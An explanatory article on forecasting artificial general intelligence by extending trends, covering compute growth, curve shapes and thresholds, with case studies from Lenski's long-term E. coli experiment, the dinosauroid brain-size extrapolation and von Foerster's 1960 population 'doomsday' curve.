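# Predicting artificial general intelligence by extrapolating computational and evolutionary trends

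## What an extrapolation to AGI consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. People have tried to predict when it will arrive since the 1960s, and one method is to extend a curve. The forecaster takes a quantity with a long record, such as world population, the speed of computers or the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, and looks for a regular pattern in its growth. Continuing the pattern gives a date when the quantity reaches a level that should indicate human-level machine intelligence, or some other change of similar size.

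The textbook chapter *Forecasting* classifies this method as first-order forecasting. Zeroth-order forecasting ignores the trend and predicts the average of three to five similar past episodes. Extending a trend uses more data but also requires more assumptions, some of which are easy to overlook.

### The parts of a forecast

Every extrapolation to AGI needs four things, whether or not its author spells them out:

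1. An *indicator*, the measured quantity whose trend the forecaster extends.
2. A *curve* that fits the indicator's past values and continues beyond them.
3. A *threshold*, the value of the indicator at which AGI should arrive. Forecasters call it an "anchor" when they take it from biology, for instance from an estimate of how much computing a human brain does.
4. The *claim* that crossing the threshold brings AGI.

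A model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it. According to *Forecasting*, the training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2010. In an invented example, a forecaster rounds that to four, argues from the biology of the brain that AGI needs a million times the compute of today's largest training runs, and concludes that AGI is about ten years away. Training compute is the indicator, steady fourfold growth is the curve, and a million times today's compute is the threshold. The biological argument has to support the claim that AGI arrives at that threshold.

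Each part needs different evidence. Past records establish the indicator, and a few more years of data will show whether the curve holds. The threshold usually rests on an estimate from another science. Only building a system past the threshold can settle the claim, so a forecaster can be right about the curve for decades and still be wrong about AGI.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

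Three curves turn up again and again in these forecasts. Exponential growth multiplies the indicator by the same factor every year:

$$x(t) = x_0\, g^{t}$$

Here $x_0$ is the present value, $t$ the number of years from now and $g$ the yearly growth factor. The doubling time is constant, and at $g = 4$ it is six months. On a chart whose vertical axis rises by factors of ten, an exponential curve is a straight line, which is why so many forecasts consist of extending a straight line.

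Hyperbolic growth is faster, because its doubling time keeps shrinking:

$$x(t) = \frac{C}{t_c - t}$$

$C$ is a constant and $t_c$ a fixed date. As $t$ approaches $t_c$, the denominator goes to zero and the curve goes to infinity, so mathematicians call $t_c$ a finite-time singularity. Each doubling takes half the remaining time. With 40 years to go, the next doubling takes 20 years, the one after it 10, and the one after that 5. The curve therefore reaches all thresholds far above today's level at almost the same date. In this example, it reaches a thousand times today's level about two weeks before $t_c$ and a million times today's level 21 minutes before it. No population or machine can become infinite, so even a hyperbola that fits the past perfectly must break down before $t_c$, and the formula doesn't show when or how.

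Logistic growth has a ceiling, $K$:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + A e^{-rt}}$$

The constant $r$ sets the early growth rate, and $A$ sets how far below the ceiling the curve starts. The curve is S-shaped, with growth speeding up until the indicator reaches half of $K$, the inflection point, and then slowing. If the ceiling lies below the threshold, the curve never reaches the threshold and there is no arrival date.

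Early data may fit all three shapes about equally well. Far below the ceiling, the term $Ae^{-rt}$ is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the logistic formula is approximately $(K/A)e^{rt}$, which is an exponential. The data then determine $r$ and the ratio $K/A$ but not $K$ itself. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that, for S-shaped curves in general, early observations give plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the inflection point, and that a small amount of noise makes the problem much worse. In a worked example in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), the margin of error for the ceiling is extremely wide when the data stop around the middle of the curve. A hyperbola can also look like an exponential early on. Two centuries before its singularity, its yearly growth rate rises only from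 0.50 to 0.53 per cent over ten years, and few historical records are good enough to show the difference.

The ambiguity affects current AI data too. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to a series that other researchers had read as exponential, and concluded that data alone could not rule out either curve.

So a forecaster who picks one shape needs a reason from outside the data. One such reason is that growth has limits. *Forecasting* warns that physics, heat and money will eventually stop the growth of computing, however steady it has been so far. If so, every exponential in this field is the early part of a curve that later flattens, and the forecast depends on whether the curve reaches the threshold before growth slows. A reason to expect growth to continue is that people sometimes keep a trend going because they have come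 to rely on it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy institute RAND, give the example of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It began as an observation, and then chip makers adopted it as a plan because each feared falling behind the others.

### How many years to go

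For an exponential curve the date follows from a short sum:

$$\text{years to go} = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{threshold} / \text{present value})}{\log_{10}(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The top line is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) between today's value and the threshold. The bottom line is the number of orders of magnitude the indicator gains in a year, which is 1 at tenfold growth and 0.6 at fourfold growth. A threshold a million times today's value is six orders of magnitude away, so the wait is 6 years at tenfold growth and 6 / 0.6, or about 10 years, at fourfold growth.

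| Gap to the threshold | 2x a year | 4x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 orders of magnitude | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 20 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 9 orders of magnitude | 30 years | 15 years | 9 years |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 40 years | 20 years | 12 years |

If the forecaster sets the threshold three orders of magnitude too low, the correct date is about 5 years later than forecast at fourfold annual growth, or 3 years later at tenfold. If the threshold is too high by the same factor, the correct date is earlier by the same number of years. The shift is the same whether the original gap was six orders of magnitude or twelve.

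A mistake in the growth rate multiplies the wait. If computation grows twofold a year instead of the fourfold the forecaster expected, a 10-year wait becomes 20 years and a 20-year wait becomes 40. An equally large mistake in the threshold matters much less. At fourfold growth, a threshold twice as high as expected adds six months, while a growth factor half as large as expected adds ten years on a gap of six orders of magnitude, and more on a larger gap.

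The error in the threshold is usually larger than the error in the growth rate. Forecasters can check a growth rate against years of records, but estimates of how much computing a human brain does differ by orders of magnitude depending on what one measures, as Sarma and colleagues point out. If the indicator grows quickly enough, a forecast with a badly wrong threshold can still be within a few years of the correct date, so an accurate forecast doesn't show that the threshold was right.

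The growth rate can also be wrong because it omits improvements in training methods. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, and better methods make each operation worth 2.5 times as much every year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, and the wait for a six-order-of-magnitude increase drops from 10 years to 6. A forecaster who tracked only hardware would predict a date four years too late, even with perfect data. Sarma and colleagues think gains from better methods may exceed gains from hardware, but say they are hard to forecast, partly because companies keep some of their techniques secret.

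### What counts as arrival

An extrapolation gives the date when a trend would reach a chosen number. To turn that into a date for AGI, the forecaster has to decide which event the number represents, and researchers have proposed several.

AGI has no single definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) restrict the work to "cognitive" work, which excludes anything that needs a body. They consider it plausible that AGI, defined this way, will emerge between 2030 and 2040 or earlier.

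Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about *high-level machine intelligence*, defined either as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human or as machines that outperform humans at every task. A system could meet the first definition for years without meeting the second if it still failed to outperform humans at a few tasks.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some authors make this measurable by requiring a tenfold speed-up in economic growth. The Biological Anchors report of 2020, the best-known forecast based on training compute, has transformative AI as its target.

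The same compute curve gives a different date for each of these. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year and, purely for illustration, six more orders of magnitude are enough for a machine that can do most professions, the wait is 10 years. If outperforming people at every task takes a hundred times more compute than that, the wait is a little over 13. Transformative AI also needs time to spread through the economy, and that time can't be read from the compute curve. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. With the same lag, AI would become transformative 30 to 50 years from now. Sarma and colleagues, who report the figures on electricity, caution against assuming the lag will repeat, since software spreads far faster than factory machinery and capable AI systems might speed up their own adoption.

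Survey answers are just as sensitive to the wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both questions are about machines that can do what human workers do, but the medians are 69 years apart. Moving the threshold by a factor of a thousand shifted the date on the fourfold curve by only five years.

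### From the indicator to general intelligence

Sarma and colleagues regard the remaining claim, that crossing the threshold brings AGI, as the weak point of the method. They write that forecasts comparing computers with brains leave the step from brain-sized compute to AGI "assumed rather than demonstrated". In their view, compute is necessary for capable AI but not sufficient. They rate compute trends as a highly robust signal and specific arrival dates as a weak one, although the trends are often the main input to the dates. Their paper is a guide to the literature and contains no new measurements. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text, while researchers directed the work and checked the citations.

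A forecaster can try to narrow the gap by choosing an indicator closer to ability, such as scores on a standard test, or benchmark, but these scores have their own limitations. MMLU, a benchmark of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, dates from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent against roughly 90 for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, and the test could barely distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues find it unclear whether the models had converged in ability or their developers had all optimised for the same target. A test score also has a maximum, so its trend must flatten even if ability keeps improving.

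The research organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. This measure has no maximum, but Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that it is still an estimate from a statistical model. Multiplying the task length by the same factor also need not represent the same gain in ability. In their reanalysis, going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

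Some researchers go further and doubt that general intelligence varies along a single dimension. Present systems are uneven, expert in one field and poor in another that people find easier. A system that beats people in 80 per cent of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. Sarma and colleagues reply that a definition of AGI that requires human-level performance at every task is coherent however uneven the systems are. Even with a coherent definition, forecasters still lack an indicator of how far systems are from meeting it.

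### Checking a method before the date arrives

A *hindcast* tests a forecasting method without waiting thirty years for the outcome. The tester applies the method using only the data up to some past date, say 2010, and compares the forecast with what followed.

Hindcasts can test the indicator and the curve in an AGI forecast but not the claim about AGI, because there is no past AGI to predict. They are also easy to bias without meaning to. Someone who picks an indicator today because it has grown steadily since 2010, and then "predicts" that growth from 2010, has used the outcome to select the indicator. Forecasts published at the time avoid this problem, as does applying one rule to every available series, including those that stagnated. The lead time, meaning how far the forecast reaches past the last data point, also matters. Errors in the growth rate build up every year, so a good result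 at two years is little evidence of accuracy at twenty.

*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. One outcome is not enough, because a forecaster who gave AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year could be well calibrated whether or not it arrived by then.

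Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasters have no track record on AGI. They propose scoring forecasters on AI milestones six to 24 months away and giving more weight to those who do well. They also concede that skill with short-range, precisely worded questions may not carry over to a long-range question about something as loosely defined as general intelligence.

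## Forecasting evolution itself: bacteria in the laboratory and brain size in fossils

Some AGI forecasts take their curve or threshold from evolution, so it matters whether evolution can be extrapolated at all. Bacteria are the best organisms for testing this because researchers can observe them over thousands of generations. The fossil record covers far more time, but researchers cannot rerun the evolution it records.

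### Measuring fitness in twelve flasks

In 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor, and they are still evolving. They live in flasks of liquid containing a little glucose. Every day a researcher moves one hundredth of the liquid into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations researchers freeze samples. The frozen bacteria survive, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in competition with its descendants.

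Fitness in this experiment is the result of such a contest. Researchers mix evolved bacteria with a reference strain, let both grow in the usual conditions, and count each type at the start and the end. A harmless genetic marker makes one type form red colonies and the other white. Fitness is the ratio of the two growth rates:

$$w = \frac{\ln(E_1/E_0)}{\ln(R_1/R_0)}$$

$E_0$ and $E_1$ are the numbers of evolved bacteria before and after, corrected for dilution, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ are the same counts for the reference strain. If the evolved bacteria double eight times while the ancestor doubles five times, their fitness is 8/5, or 1.6.

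Other laboratories measure the advantage per day of growth instead of dividing by the reference strain's growth. Fink and Manhart (2026) recalculated the results both ways in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*. The long-term trend was the same, but the ranking of the twelve populations differed at almost every time point. The shape of the average curve is therefore more trustworthy than comparisons between individual populations.

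### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* (2017) reports that fitness rose in steps for roughly the first 2,000 generations because single mutations brought large benefits. Improvement then slowed. Many biologists presumed that a population in a constant environment would eventually run out of ways to improve, and the slowdown looks like an approach to that limit.

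Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski tested this in *Long-term dynamics of adaptation in asexual populations* (2013) by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the fitted formulas, with $t$ in generations:

$$w_{\text{ceiling}} = 1 + \frac{0.7007\,t}{t + 4431} \qquad\qquad w_{\text{power}} = (1 + 0.00515\,t)^{0.0950}$$

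The formula on the left levels off. Biologists call it a hyperbolic model, but it is unrelated to hyperbolic growth, which heads towards infinity. In this model, fitness makes half its possible gain by generation 4,431 and never exceeds 1.7007. The formula on the right is a power law, in which fitness grows more and more slowly but never stops growing. Late in the experiment, each doubling of the number of generations raises fitness by about 7 per cent.

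| Generation | Fitness, curve with a ceiling | Fitness, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Between 10,000 and 40,000 generations, the two curves stay within about 2 per cent of each other, although only one has an upper limit. To distinguish them, Wiser and colleagues fitted each curve to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and compared its predictions with the later data. The curve with the limit consistently predicted values that were too low, while the power law was accurate.

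That hindcast was a weak test because Wiser and colleagues already had all 50,000 generations of data when they compared the curves. Lenski and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on 10,000 generations that had not been used in the fit. The expected gains were tiny by this stage, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions between nine of the twelve populations and a 40,000-generation reference strain.

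| Interval (generations) | Gain, curve with a ceiling | Gain, power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

All nine populations improved. Both curves underestimated the improvement, but the power law was much closer than the curve with a ceiling. It was only somewhat low, and chance might just be enough to explain the error. A more accurate formula would have to slow down less than the power law does, so the error is not evidence for a limit. However, the test extended the original record by only a fifth, so it provides little evidence about the next million generations. The power law's predictions do remain plausible over millions of generations, since some bacteria already reach the predicted growth rates in ideal conditions.

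Wiser and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect this shape by deriving a power law from two processes that researchers had observed in the flasks. Bacteria carrying different useful mutations compete with each other, which wastes some of the mutations, and a useful mutation tends to help less in a bacterium that is already fit. But the curve by itself is weak evidence for that explanation, and a forecaster can get the curve right without knowing why it has that shape. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to separate rival models, including models in which mutations don't directly affect each other's benefits.

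Individual populations strayed from the average. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the normal rate, and these three were the fittest. Another population had the lowest fitness and should have had the most room to improve, yet it gained the least between generations 40,000 and 60,000. Lenski and colleagues suspect that its earlier mutations had left it with fewer beneficial mutations available.

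### The population that learned to use citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, added to bind metal ions. It is a rich source of carbon, but *E. coli* normally can't take it up when oxygen is present. None of the twelve populations could use it for more than 30,000 generations, until one evolved the ability about 15 years into the experiment. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, describe how descendants of the citrate-using cells came to dominate their population and then diversified. After another 20 years, Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, still counted only one population with the ability.

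Blount, Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). The change might have needed an extraordinarily rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria with particular earlier mutations. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) points out that biologists use the word "contingency" for both ideas, but the two lead to different predictions. If the mutation was simply rare, bacteria from any stage of the population's history should be equally likely to evolve the ability, whereas if it depended on earlier mutations, bacteria from later stages should be more likely to do so.

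To check, Blount and colleagues thawed frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations sometimes evolved the ability again. The researchers concluded that some mutation before generation 20,000 had made citrate use more likely to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before anyone observed it.

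The 31,500-generation wait for citrate use also depended on the conditions in the flasks. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported in 2016 that *E. coli* could evolve this ability in as few as 12 generations when the researchers selected for it directly. To forecast the date, someone would have needed to know both the relevant genes and how strongly the conditions favoured them.

The fitness curves couldn't have provided that knowledge, because they record how fast the bacteria grow in competition with a reference strain, and neither formula has a term for what the bacteria can eat. Wiser and colleagues dropped the population from their data once it could use citrate, and Lenski and colleagues left it out altogether, because the standard competition no longer gives a valid measure of its fitness. They also left out two populations that had stopped forming countable colonies. The power law's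 good record therefore comes from populations that kept getting better at the same task.

### Relative brain size and the dinosauroid

For fossil animals the usual indicator of intelligence is brain size, with a correction for the size of the body. Elephants have larger brains than people, mostly because they have larger bodies. The American palaeontologist and psychologist Harry Jerison proposed the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected at its weight:

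$$\text{EQ} = \frac{E}{0.12\,P^{2/3}}$$

Here $E$ is the weight of the brain and $P$ the weight of the body, both in grams. The denominator is the typical brain weight for a mammal of that size, so an animal eight times as heavy as another should have a brain four times as heavy. An average mammal has an EQ of 1, and humans have an EQ of about 7.5.

The best-known extrapolation of EQ concerns a dinosaur. In *Reconstructions of the Small Cretaceous Theropod Stenonychosaurus inequalis and a Hypothetical Dinosauroid* (1982), the palaeontologist Dale Russell and the taxidermist and model maker Ron Séguin, both at Canada's national natural history museum, examined a small predator that lived 76 million years ago. It had a large brain for a dinosaur, grasping hands and probably overlapping fields of vision. Russell and Séguin estimated its EQ at between 0.24 and 0.34, in the range of armadillos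 and opossums, and asked what its descendants might have looked like if the dinosaurs had survived.

Russell and Séguin extended a curve showing the highest relative brain size of any organism alive at each time over the past 600 million years, though people often describe their result as the continuation of a trend within dinosaurs. *Stenonychosaurus* lay close to the curve in its day, and Russell and Séguin imagined its descendants following the curve for 76 million years. This had to take them to the human value, because humans and their recent ancestors make up the last part of the curve.

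They assumed that their "dinosauroid" had a braincase of 1,100 millilitres, to match the skull of a small woman, and then inferred what sort of body could carry such a head. They reasoned that a heavy head balances best on an upright neck, and that an upright body is good for throwing and using tools. The result was a scaly figure 1.35 metres tall, with human leg proportions and only a stub of a tail. They stated its EQ as 7.1, although their figures for brain and body weight give about 7.9.

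Naish and Tattersdill (2021), in *Art, Anatomy, and the Stars*, point out that the museum series that published the work had no peer review, and that critics have disagreed about whether it was scientific extrapolation or speculative fiction. They also object to the indicator, because brain size rises with body size differently in reptiles, birds and mammals, so one formula doesn't work for all three. By the mammal standard, the dinosauroid scores 9.0 and a human 5.9. By the bird standard, it scores 22, while a macaw, which has one of the largest brains for its size among living birds, scores 3. Russell and Séguin had acknowledged that they were speculating. They asked in print whether a bias towards the human form explained the resemblance, answered "Perhaps", and invited colleagues to propose alternatives.

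### Choosing a trend for its end point

Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for extraterrestrial intelligence in 1960, told the astronomer Charles Lineweaver that the steady increase in fossil brain size was his best evidence that intelligent aliens exist. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Lineweaver replied that the increase is a statistical selection effect. People first noticed what is extreme about their own species and then plotted its history. Any extreme feature must have come from something less extreme, so its past will nearly always show a trend.

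Lineweaver compares brain size to the length of the elephant's nose. Among the elephant's ancestors, nose length rose steadily to the present record, but nobody concludes from this that evolution favours long noses. In Jerison's chart of relative brain size, Lineweaver found that most groups stayed at about the same level after they split from the human lineage. The chart also gives humans the same single line as a group with thousands of species, so it barely shows the many species whose relative brain size did not increase.

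This objection rules out the curve that Russell and Séguin used, but it doesn't apply to all the evidence. Birds, dolphins and the group containing carnivores and hoofed mammals all evolved larger relative brains after separating from the human line, so this evidence does not depend on choosing the lineage that led to humans.

### The reply from convergence

Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist, bases a general argument on such cases. Biologists use the term *convergence* when unrelated lineages evolve the same solution. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and sabre-toothed predators arose among both marsupials and placental mammals. In *Evolution* (2010), Conway Morris extends the argument to microbes, where two major groups independently evolved a rotating flagellum. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had argued that if evolution were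 rerun, chance events would make it turn out differently. Conway Morris replies that few solutions work and that they will keep evolving.

Intelligence gives him some striking examples. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, and Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in *The Mentality of Crows* (2004) that corvids, the crow family, had evolved mental abilities like those of apes, even though their brains are built very differently. The last common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago and had a small brain. Octopuses, whose line separated from ours about 600 million years ago, also solve problems. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) cites tool use in crows and other animals to question how singular human intelligence is, though it agrees that people innovate with tools much more.

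Lineweaver doubts that these cases are independent. Birds, dolphins and humans inherited heads, nerve cells and the genes that shape brains from shared ancestors, so they had the same few options for change. He notes that heads evolved only once. This is a serious problem for extrapolating from Earth to another planet, where life would share none of that inheritance. It matters much less for the dinosauroid, because dinosaurs had the same inheritance. For animals on Earth, convergence is evidence that considerable intelligence can evolve more than once. But only the human line has produced technology on the scale of a radio telescope, and one case is too few to estimate how often that should happen.

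### Driven and passive trends

Even without the bias that Lineweaver identified, a rising record could reflect either what palaeontologists call a driven trend or a passive one. In a driven trend, something such as natural selection pushes most lineages the same way. In a passive trend, lineages move up and down equally often, but they begin near a minimum they can't go below, so their range can only expand upward. In *Full House* (1996) Gould argued that the growth of complexity is passive. Life started about as simple as it could be, the most complex organism became more complex over time, and bacteria remained the most common form of life throughout.

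A small calculation shows how misleading the record can be. In it, 1,000 lineages start at the minimum and move one unit up or down at random at each step, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 steps the average lineage is 8 units above the minimum and the highest is about 34. After 400 steps the average is 16 and the highest about 68. Both keep rising even though lineages above the minimum are no more likely to move up than down.

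Daniel McShea, an American palaeobiologist, described ways to tell the two apart in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994). One is to track the minimum, which should rise if all lineages are under pressure to increase and stay put if they are merely spreading out. Another is to compare ancestors with their descendants and see whether increases outnumber decreases. A third is to check whether a group well above the minimum, where the barrier no longer matters, still tends upward.

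The many animal groups that stayed at a low EQ suggest passive spread across animals as a whole. The gains in birds and dolphins could still reflect a tendency toward larger relative brain size within those groups, but Jerison's chart lacks the counts of increases and decreases needed to tell. The case for the dinosauroid depends on which is right, because under passive spread the record EQ can keep rising for 76 million years while the descendants of any particular record holder are as likely to lose relative brain size as to gain it.

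Even if the trend were driven and EQ were as predictable as fitness in Lenski's flasks, the forecast would still only be about brains. Lineweaver observes that dolphins have had large brains for some 20 million years without building a radio telescope. An animal that lives in water and has no hands may be unable to build one or have no interest in it. EQ can't be used to predict that ability or interest, just as the bacteria's growth rate couldn't be used to predict that they would evolve the ability to use citrate.

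## World population and output: a curve that reached infinity in November 2026

World population is a better-documented indicator than fossil brain size. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them. Extrapolated, the curve becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students.

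"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" explains the curve by saying that more people find better ways to live and so support still more people. This explanation resembles a later theory in economics. Although the paper doesn't discuss thinking machines, some forecasters now expect AI to take over people's role in this process.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Most populations grow more slowly as they get crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle follow a logistic curve because they compete for a limited supply of food. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that growth needn't slow in a species whose members can communicate. People form coalitions, and von Foerster and colleagues treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition copes better with hazards and improves living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with the population.

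In the simplest version the growth rate is $aN$, where $N$ is the population and $a$ a constant. The number of people added each year is the growth rate times the population:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN \times N = aN^2$$

Dividing both sides by $N^2$ and integrating from a starting year $t_1$, when the population is $N_1$, gives

$$\frac{1}{N_1} - \frac{1}{N} = a\,(t - t_1)$$

The right-hand side grows by the same amount every year, but the left-hand side can't exceed $1/N_1$, however large $N$ becomes. So the two can stay equal only until the year $t^* = t_1 + 1/(aN_1)$, when $N$ is infinite. Solving for $N$ gives the hyperbola $N = C/(t^* - t)$, with $C = 1/a$.

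Von Foerster and colleagues allowed for other powers of $N$ by fitting $N = C/(t^* - t)^k$ and letting the data determine all three constants. They obtained

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.990}}$$

The fitted exponent was very close to 1, the simplest case, in which growth is proportional to the square of the population. The root mean square deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent.

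The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung, suggests he may have chosen the day as a joke.

The infinity depends on treating time as continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the same hyperbola by assuming that growth comes from interactions between pairs of people, since the number of possible pairs is roughly proportional to $N^2$. They point out that if the population changes in separate steps, it stays finite at every step. It can still grow extremely fast. Once growth reaches 100 per cent a year, as it does on the 1960 curve about a year before the curve reaches infinity, a model with yearly steps multiplies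 the population by more than three million over the next five years.

### Three good decades

The table compares the 1960 formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions.

| Year | 1960 formula | Actual population | Formula divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 | 4.7 |

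For three decades the formula's estimates were, if anything, too low. During the 1970s and 1980s they were closer than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). *Science* published two articles on the subject in those years, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Stuart Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), both listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms (2010) found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. The historian Alan MacEachern dates the change slightly earlier, with population falling behind from around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026).

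The trouble was visible much earlier in the growth rate. On the 1960 curve, yearly growth is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it must rise every year, from 1.5 per cent in 1960 to 2.5 per cent in 1987 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then declined. Between 1974 and 1987 the world went from four to five billion people, or 1.7 per cent growth a year, against 2.1 per cent on the curve. Population was still "ahead of schedule" in 1987 because of its earlier lead, but that lead was already shrinking.

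### What the critics got right

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the paper in 1961. SciTechDaily reports that mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that von Foerster and his colleagues defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. Their 1962 reply was titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* that year that events would discredit the forecast in record time, as quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). He was wrong about the timing, since population followed the curve for another three decades.

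The demographers had a better argument about what drives population growth. The economic demographer Dean Spears explains in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that growth had sped up because sanitation, nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, and that specialists already knew this in 1960. Death rates can fall only so far. After that, growth can speed up only if families have more children, and they tend to have fewer once most of their children survive.

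A simple calculation in 1960 could have given the latest date by which the curve had to fail. By 2010 the curve rises at nearly 6 per cent a year, or 59 more births than deaths for every thousand people. The highest national birth rates on record are only about 50 to 60 per thousand, so the whole world would have needed a birth rate at the top of that range and almost no deaths. The curve therefore had to fail at least 15 years before its singularity. Predicting when it would actually fail would have required forecasting fertility, which the demographer Peter McDonald considers difficult more than about ten years ahead, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

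Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population either. The paper's subtitle makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and Time reported in *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) that he was using the equation to get attention. He proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would halve the birth rate, for instance by heavily taxing families with more than two children. The global birth rate has fallen by slightly more than half since 1960, mostly without such a mechanism. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told Tiroler Tageszeitung that people turned out to have the peoplo-stat built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

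Shortly before the date passed, the economist Javier Birchenall assessed the paper in *Science*. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung, he found the mathematics sound but thought the error was to treat a temporary demographic change as a universal law. To show that pessimists about falling birth rates can make the same mistake, he applied Japan's current natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world and calculated when humanity would die out. He called that unlikely too. The United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

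### How firmly the data fixed the date

Von Foerster and colleagues tested the stability of their result. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available to him, would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. Elizabeth I would have come within 110 years and Napoleon within 30. They thought their own forecast was accurate to within about ten years, because they had to extend the record by only 4 per cent.

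This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares each ruler's date with the date fitted in 1960, which no event had confirmed. The 4 per cent is also misleading, because it measures the extension in calendar years. Measured by population growth, the forecast extended further than the whole record it was based on. On the fitted curve, population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and another six times between 1958 and the start of 2026.

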